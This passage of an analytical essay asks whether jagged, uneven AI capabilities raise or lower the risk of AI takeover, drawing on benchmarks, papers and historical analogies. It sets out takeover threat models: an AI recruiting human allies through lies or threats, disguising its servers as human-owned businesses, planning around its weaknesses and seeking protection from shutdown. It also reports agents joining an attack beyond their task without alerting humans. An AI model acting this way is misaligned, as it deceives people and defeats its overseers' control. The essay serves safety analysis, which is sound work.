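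The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely repeated comparisons set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, still a huge improvement over Sol.

It's debatable whether OpenAI's harness worked around a gap in Astra's abilities or removed a handicap. If a chess player forgot everything after each move and had only a page of notes to go on, letting her remember the game would improve her results without teaching her any chess. Astra evidently had most of the skill already and needed a better way to keep track of its thinking. A harness would help much less with a model that couldn't work out the rules.

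An AI might not need its developer to build the tools, either. When ARC Prize put Astra in a third harness that let it run its own code, Astra wrote programs for each game, including some to plan moves and check its predictions. An AI that is good at programming could therefore make up for some of its other weaknesses, at least where a program can do the work. Writing such programs is much easier for these games, which follow fixed rules, than it would be for a dispute between governments.

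### Does a workaround count as having the skill?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for cases where an AI's strengths compensate for serious weaknesses. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall but zero on storing new long-term memories.

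Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of such workarounds. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by putting everything a model might need, such as a company's entire code, into the text it processes at once. They make up for unreliable recall by letting the model search the internet or a database. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the first method expensive and say it can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. Search finds facts, but it does not give the model a record of its own experience to learn from. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge how close general intelligence is.

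Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, agrees that these methods "fake persistence", and doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent, whatever its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the arithmetic so that strengths can't hide a missing ability. GPT-5's scores on four parts of working memory are 100, 50, 25 and 0. Their ordinary average is about 44, but their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking the fourth root, is only about 2. (It would be exactly zero if the calculation did not apparently treat a zero as a tiny positive number.)

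These are reasonable objections to calling such a system generally intelligent, but a takeover depends on whether the workaround does the job under the conditions the AI would face. Someone with a poor memory can still keep appointments by using a careful diary. The limit that Hendrycks and colleagues described has also eased since 2025. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked for several days, and recent models can finish tasks that take a person a week.

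A takeover might take years, however, and opponents could attack the workaround. Written notes are less safe than memory because other people can read, change or destroy them. An AI that can't remember its plan without notes has to store them somewhere, and that may be on a computer its developer controls.

### Hiring, deceiving and joining people

People can supply things that an AI's copies and programs can't, including physical labor, signatures and existing positions of authority. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that an AI's base would look like a human-owned business. He thinks the AI might recruit them with lies, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once it was in charge.

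Hiring, deceiving and allying with people differ mainly in how much those people know about the AI's goal. An electrician hired to wire a data centre needs no explanation beyond the order and the invoice. A deceived helper will carry out stranger requests, but may turn against the AI on discovering the truth. An ally who knows the goal can use initiative, but can also report the plan to the police.

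Hiring people is the best-supported workaround, since Andon Labs' agent Luna hired staff for a real shop, although the shop lost money. Models have changed strangers' opinions more than elite debaters did, but nobody has shown that they can recruit an ally who will take serious risks. People also work at human speed, so one slow step could delay the whole plan.

A person could even supply the planning that an AI lacks. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is superb at hacking but can't plan more than a few days ahead. Its officers could choose the targets, decide when to wait, and protect the system when somebody became suspicious. Stuxnet was an early version of this arrangement, since the states behind it supplied all of its strategy. Together, the officers and the system would meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness),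 though the AI alone would meet only the first.

This partnership could become dangerous earlier than an AI that plans for itself, because AIs seem to be gaining technical skills faster than strategic ones. But any decisive advantage would belong to the officers, and the AI could take it from them only by outmanoeuvring them, which requires the strategic skill it lacks. The officers would also limit the scale of the operation, since a few dozen people can direct only a limited number of systems.

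### Help from other AIs

The safest AI helpers for an AI seeking strategic advantage are narrow programs. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape and a chess program finds a good move, regardless of what the user plans to do with the result. An AI can use such programs with few resources and without explaining itself. They cover some technical gaps very well, but no specialist program exists for social tasks such as handling a suspicious cabinet minister.

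General-purpose agents could do more, but they might refuse, report the request or have ambitions of their own. More than 90 per cent of the 533 Hugging Face agents active during the main part of the attack joined in, although many recognised that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused altogether. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher whose data the group wanted, because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

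These agents were nearly all copies of one model, working on the same kind of test, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations. They may have mistaken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. An AI from another company, working for a different user, might be much less helpful. Developers can also train models to behave better. In an OpenAI test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's simulations gave less reassuring results for Astra, so an AI looking for accomplices could still find some.

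Even related agents can compete. One agent in the attack considered keeping a discovery to itself for a while, because if many others rushed to use it, somebody might close the opening. Rival AIs with different long-term goals would have a far stronger reason to hold back, or to accept the plan and use it for themselves.

### Judging work you can't do

Delegating any task requires somebody to judge whether it was done well. This is easy when the result is obvious. You don't need to understand plumbing to see that a tap has stopped dripping. It is much harder with legal advice, because a bad contract may look fine until the other side sues.

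Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem when they had far more records than they could read in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, missed important findings, and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it was lying to them. They still learned much more than they could have without it.

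These experts had the skill to check the analysis properly, but they needed more time to do so and to read more of the records. An AI that hires help because it lacks the skill to do the work is in a worse position, since it couldn't spot a subtle mistake even with more time. It could ask several independent experts and compare their answers, or pay one to criticise another. But if the experts disagreed, it would have to choose between them, which might require the skill it lacks.

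Each helper also adds a small risk of exposure, and these risks add up over many helpers as they do over the steps of a long plan. The AI could reduce the risk by telling each helper only part of the plan. But a machinist who makes one part of a device, though he may have nothing useful to reveal, also can't warn the AI that the overall design is wrong.

Strategic judgement should therefore be the hardest skill to delegate. A strategist needs to know the AI's real goal and constraints to give good advice, so the AI would have to trust her with everything. It might take years to learn whether her advice was right, and deciding whether to follow it would itself take strategic judgement. The AI could disguise its situation, for example as the plot of a novel, but her advice would then not account for any important fact that the AI had left out because it seemed trivial.

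### Kings and their ministers

History seems to contradict this, because many rulers have delegated strategy and done very well. In 1862 Wilhelm I of Prussia considered abdicating over a dispute with his parliament about the army, but reluctantly appointed Otto von Bismarck as his chief minister instead. Within nine years Bismarck's diplomacy and three wars had made Wilhelm the German emperor. When the king wanted to keep fighting after defeating Austria in 1866, Bismarck talked him into a moderate peace. Louis XIII of France relied on Cardinal Richelieu for 18 years, and kept him even when the king's mother demanded his dismissal.

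Neither king had to be his minister's equal as a strategist. Each could judge policies by their results, since the outcome of a war or treaty was usually at least partly clear within a few years. The ministers also depended on their kings. Bismarck's authority came from the crown, and he lost office in 1890 when a new emperor turned against him. This makes delegating strategy seem more feasible than the argument above suggests, though people are more likely to remember successful ministers.

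Some ministers did not need their king for long. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks left government to an official called the mayor of the palace, and in 751 one mayor, Pepin, deposed the king and took his throne. He could do this partly because, unlike Bismarck, he had enough support from the nobles and the Church to rule without the king.

An AI that lacked strategic judgement would therefore need something its strategist couldn't replace, such as secrets stolen from every rival government or a research ability that no other system could match. An ambitious politician might serve as its strategist for years to keep that advantage. But unlike a king, the AI couldn't rely on subjects who believed it had a right to rule. If the politician found another supplier, or persuaded engineers to copy the useful parts of the AI, he could have its servers switched off. The AI would need protection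 against this before he stopped needing it, and it would be relying on him to judge when that would be.

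## Does uneven capability weaken the assumption of a broad threshold?

An AI that has to rely on a politician's judgement doesn't fit the usual picture of a takeover, in which a system becomes better than people at nearly everything within a short time. That picture assumes a broad threshold, a single level of general ability above which an AI could seize decisive strategic advantage. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* makes a careful version of this assumption. It argues that an AI would have to out-compete humans to take over, so it would need to be very capable. It concludes that the risk should rise rapidly around the time AIs can replace large fractions of human cognitive labour.

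A single level of capability describes people tolerably well. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026). He called the very different pattern he saw in AI "jagged intelligence". In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice.

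Jaggedness means that an AI's abilities are uneven compared with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but an AI that improves at everything each year can still be jagged, for example by being far better at law than at counting.

### The consultants who trusted GPT-4

The image of a jagged edge comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, described in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On tasks about inventing and launching a product, the consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 per cent higher.

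The other task was a brand strategy case that the consultants could solve only by combining a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 per cent got it right, compared with 70.6 per cent of those given GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the hints, and the consultants tended to follow it to the wrong answer. Both kinds of task resembled their daily work, so they had no obvious way to tell which kind GPT-4 could do.

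A current model might well solve that case, but unevenness also exists on a much smaller scale. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the term *artificial jagged intelligence* for systems that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a nearly identical one. A model with a high average score for hacking could therefore still handle many kinds of network badly.

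The AI may not know its own weaknesses. Toner describes an experiment in which several models tried to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini wrote a blog post blaming technical bugs for most of its difficulties, including an unresponsive "publish" button, when in fact it had been clicking in the wrong place. An AI planning a takeover would have to recognise such weaknesses to know which steps to hand to someone else.

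### Measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose an index of jaggedness. They first convert each of a model's scores into a number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores, each capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one enormous strength can't dominate the result. A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything, compared with people, gets a J of zero.

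The worked example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with a group of people on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On AIME 2025, the model averaged 13.2 and the people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the model solved 41 per cent of the puzzles and people averaged 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z-score was −1.02.

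| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model looks better and smoother, but two tasks are very little evidence, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z-scores. The tests also have a maximum score. Perfect marks on both would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of about 0.47, so J would fall towards 0.47 as models approached full marks, even if their mathematical ability were improving much faster than their other abilities.

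J also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics comparison is with experts, whereas the puzzle comparison seems to be with ordinary people. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3. The newer model would still be smoother, but J doesn't measure how dangerous either model is, since a system that failed at everything would get the smoothest possible score, zero.

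### Will AIs stay jagged?

Toner expects the unevenness to last for some time, for four reasons:

- Some work, such as programming, is much easier to check than business strategy, so reinforcement learning improves it faster.
- Some jobs are much harder to describe to a model than programming is. A colleague of Toner's who manages university finances has to know which of several clumsy web portals to use, which guidance is out of date, and whom to ask for an exception.
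- Some settings have adversaries. Nobody is trying to make a chemist's AI fail, but an army's enemies will work hard to make the army's AI fail.
- Some work is physical, or depends on physical experience. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI that has never tinkered with equipment advising her husband, a chemist, as well as a scientist with decades in the laboratory could.

A takeover could run into all four. Holding a coalition together, for example, can't be scored quickly, depends on unwritten knowledge, and involves opponents who want it to fail. But Toner thinks lasting jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all tasks, and with a great deal of disruption before then.

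One reply is Bostrom's argument that an AI able to do AI research could acquire the skills it lacks. Toner takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's chart of AI progress as the purest example of this outlook. The chart labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Morris and colleagues expect capabilities to remain uneven, but accept that the unevenness might be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself any skill it lacked. If Reed is right about skills that need practice, though, automated research would fill in those skills last.

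The other reply is that jaggedness may last but stop mattering. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) discusses a popular drawing of this argument, in which human ability is mostly fixed while AI's keeps growing. An AI that remains worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks could then still become better at it than any person. Mollick is not convinced, because some gaps, such as the inability to learn a new task permanently, may be harder to close than AI companies expect.

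The drawing seems right about the distant future, but an AI could attempt a takeover earlier, while its weakest skills were still below human level. Its success would then depend on whether its strong skills could make up for the weak ones.

### One profile, several verdicts

Substitutability is economists' term for how easily one input can replace another. A restaurant can replace some waiters with tablets, but it can't replace the food with better service. Whether an AI passes a threshold can likewise depend on how well its stronger skills make up for its weaker ones.

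As an invented example, suppose an AI's skills, measured as multiples of the best human organisation's, are hacking 5, research 3, persuasion 1.5, strategy 0.5 and reliability 0.3. Suppose it could take over if its overall level reached 1. The table shows that level under five different rules, before and after the AI doubles either its best skill or its worst.

| Rule | Overall level | If hacking doubles | If reliability doubles |
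|---|---|---|---|
| Best skill decides | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Arithmetic mean (weaknesses are easy to replace) | 2.06 | 3.06 | 2.12 |
| Geometric mean (harder to replace) | 1.28 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Harmonic mean (much harder) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Worst skill decides (impossible) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The AI's skills are the same in every row, but it is far above the threshold by the first rule and far below it by the last. Economists measure substitutability by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean, 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 0 when only the worst skill counts. This AI would pass if the elasticity were above about 0.7. Nobody has estimated the elasticity for a takeover, and it would probably vary from one step to the next.

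Research on jobs gives some idea of how to choose a rule for combining scores. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), which estimates how far AI could replace various occupations, scores each task by its lowest-scoring action. A task with four easy writing actions that each score 1 and one physical or legally ruinous action that scores 0 therefore gets 0, although its average is 0.8. The paper then rates the whole occupation by adding up the task scores, weighted by importance. This makes sense because half a task may be worth nothing, but a secretary who can't do one task can still do the others.

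An AI's ability to carry out a takeover plan would also depend on its best skill where any of several would do, as when it could get money by theft or by trade, and on its worst skill where it needs several at once. TakeOverBench's scenarios have this structure, since each requires every capability on its list. To score an AI, you would take its lowest skill on each route and then the highest of those scores.

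By this method, the invented AI would score 3 on a route that used only hacking and research, at most 0.5 on any route that also needed strategy, and 0.3 on any that needed reliability. The disagreement about jaggedness therefore comes down to whether any route to decisive strategic advantage uses only an AI's strengths.

### How unevenness could protect people

Complex plans usually need several skills together. Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack or a cyberattack takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. An AI with very uneven abilities might be unable to carry out a plan across several domains without people to fill the gaps. They think such a system arguably poses a lower risk of escaping control than one with more even abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car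 that outperforms any human driver. The car would have plenty of autonomy and intelligence, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could do only one thing.

The economic model behind the geometric mean is O-ring production, in which output is the product of how well each task goes, so one weak task can sharply reduce the total. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) applies it to agents by treating each factor in the product as the chance of completing a step. An agent that completes nine steps 99 per cent of the time each and a tenth step 10 per cent of the time will finish all ten 9 per cent of the time. Perfecting the first nine steps would raise this only to 10 per cent.

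Even small gaps can keep people involved. Mollick describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews of medical evidence in two days, work that would normally take about 12 person-years. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them. In a takeover, the people handling such gaps could notice what was going on.

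An uneven AI would also tend to give itself away. If it could break into a network but not cover its tracks, its developer would learn a lot from the first attempt. Arvind Narayanan's optimism depends partly on this. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says he expects a clear warning sign before it is too late if he is wrong about society's ability to defend itself. The Hugging Face attack could count as such a sign, since the agents left behind tens of thousands of readable messages.

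The LessWrong post *asking some of the right questions* assumes that uneven capability is protective. It lists a more uneven mix of capabilities among the developments that would lower its estimate of the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, but the estimate would go up if AIs became even better at programming and AI research compared with their other skills. By that reasoning, the unevenness of current models both lowers and raises the risk, because programming is one of their strongest skills.

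### How it could make things worse

A reply to that post objects that an AI needs only one superhuman ability sufficient for victory, which is close to Sotala's idea of crucial capabilities. A second commenter thinks neither side has justified its view, since we don't know which capabilities a takeover requires. If it requires fewer than we suppose, an AI's poor scores on the others will falsely reassure us, though it's also possible that a takeover requires more and the AI is failing at something essential that nobody has thought to measure.

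The second commenter is right about our ignorance, but the AI wouldn't have to choose a plan at random. Coey expects people to design new sequences of tasks in which every step suits AI, because doing so would be profitable. A misaligned AI could design its own plans the same way, choosing steps that avoid its weaknesses. This would be easiest in private work where one success is enough, such as finding a new material, because its best performance would matter more than its worst. It would be hardest once opponents knew about the AI, because they would choose some of the steps and aim for its weak points, as the amateur Go players did with KataGo.

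Weaknesses can also disappear suddenly. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that one unsolved problem often held back the development of a whole electrical system. For a long time, AIs made dull presentation slides because they had to write them as computer code. Better image generation removed that obstacle, and the models' existing skill at summarising and explaining became much more useful almost at once. AI companies deliberately look for such obstacles because removing them is profitable.

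The harmonic row of the table shows the same pattern. Doubling the AI's hacking skill barely changes its overall level, but doubling its reliability from 0.3 to 0.6 takes it over the threshold. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds something similar in a model of ordinary workplaces. In that model, the gain from improving one step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps, and the gains come only once AI is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile. An AI whose uneven abilities had seemed harmless for years could therefore become dangerous after a modest improvement in an ordinary ability such as reliability.

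Waiting for the weakest skill to reach human level would be a poor safety policy for the same reason. If the hypothetical AI improved at everything by the same factor, its reliability would match the best human organisation's only after a roughly 3.3-fold improvement. By then it would be nearly 17 times as good as any organisation at hacking and 10 times as good at research. Coey calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator and says relying on it here is closer to the opposite of caution.

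Uneven capability also creates a danger that Morris and colleagues call the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure in Jewish folklore that comes to life and carries out its orders too literally. An AI could have superhuman skill in a narrow field, such as coding or science, but lack the common sense to operate safely. It might pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences, or help someone else do so. The agents that spent days attacking Hugging Face because they had misread a paper were perhaps an early example. A more capable AI of this kind could gain a major strategic advantage without coming close to a decisive one.

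### Thresholds set one domain at a time

AI developers already treat capability as uneven in their safety frameworks, the policies that determine when they must add safeguards. They mostly set separate thresholds for each domain, such as biological weapons, hacking and AI research. For example, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber capability, and that designation did not depend on how well Astra could run a shop. This approach is right if an AI's strongest capabilities make it dangerous, especially where the danger comes from criminals or states who can do the planning themselves.

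But the companies measure different things. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's was met if a model had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate. A model with uneven capabilities could meet Google DeepMind's threshold without meeting Anthropic's. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that writing and debugging code is a major bottleneck in AI research, so a model that did this very well could speed up the field while having few ideas of its own.

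Thresholds of this kind also miss combinations of skills. Suppose a second AI scores 0.9 on all five skills. A framework with a threshold of 1 in each domain would flag the invented AI for hacking, research and persuasion, but would never flag the second. Yet if weaknesses are hard to make up for, the second AI is closer to takeover, because its harmonic mean is 0.9 instead of 0.77 and its lowest score is three times as high. The supporting skills, strategy and reliability, may not have thresholds.

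Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a system's capability floor, the level it reaches across all the skills considered, as well as its peaks. They expect a rising floor to make dangerous peaks more likely, and think it may indicate that a model is developing the sturdier intelligence that complex plans require. They also think a model whose floor stays very low is unlikely to have large effects on society, however good it is at mathematics, because some minimum of memory or planning is probably necessary. But someone who tracked only the floor could be surprised by a peak.

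This seems sensible but would be hard to do, because the skills most likely to limit a takeover, such as strategy, have the worst tests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* reports that even where people agree on a capability's name, they disagree about which sub-capabilities it contains, and that the critical level of each will probably be hard to forecast.
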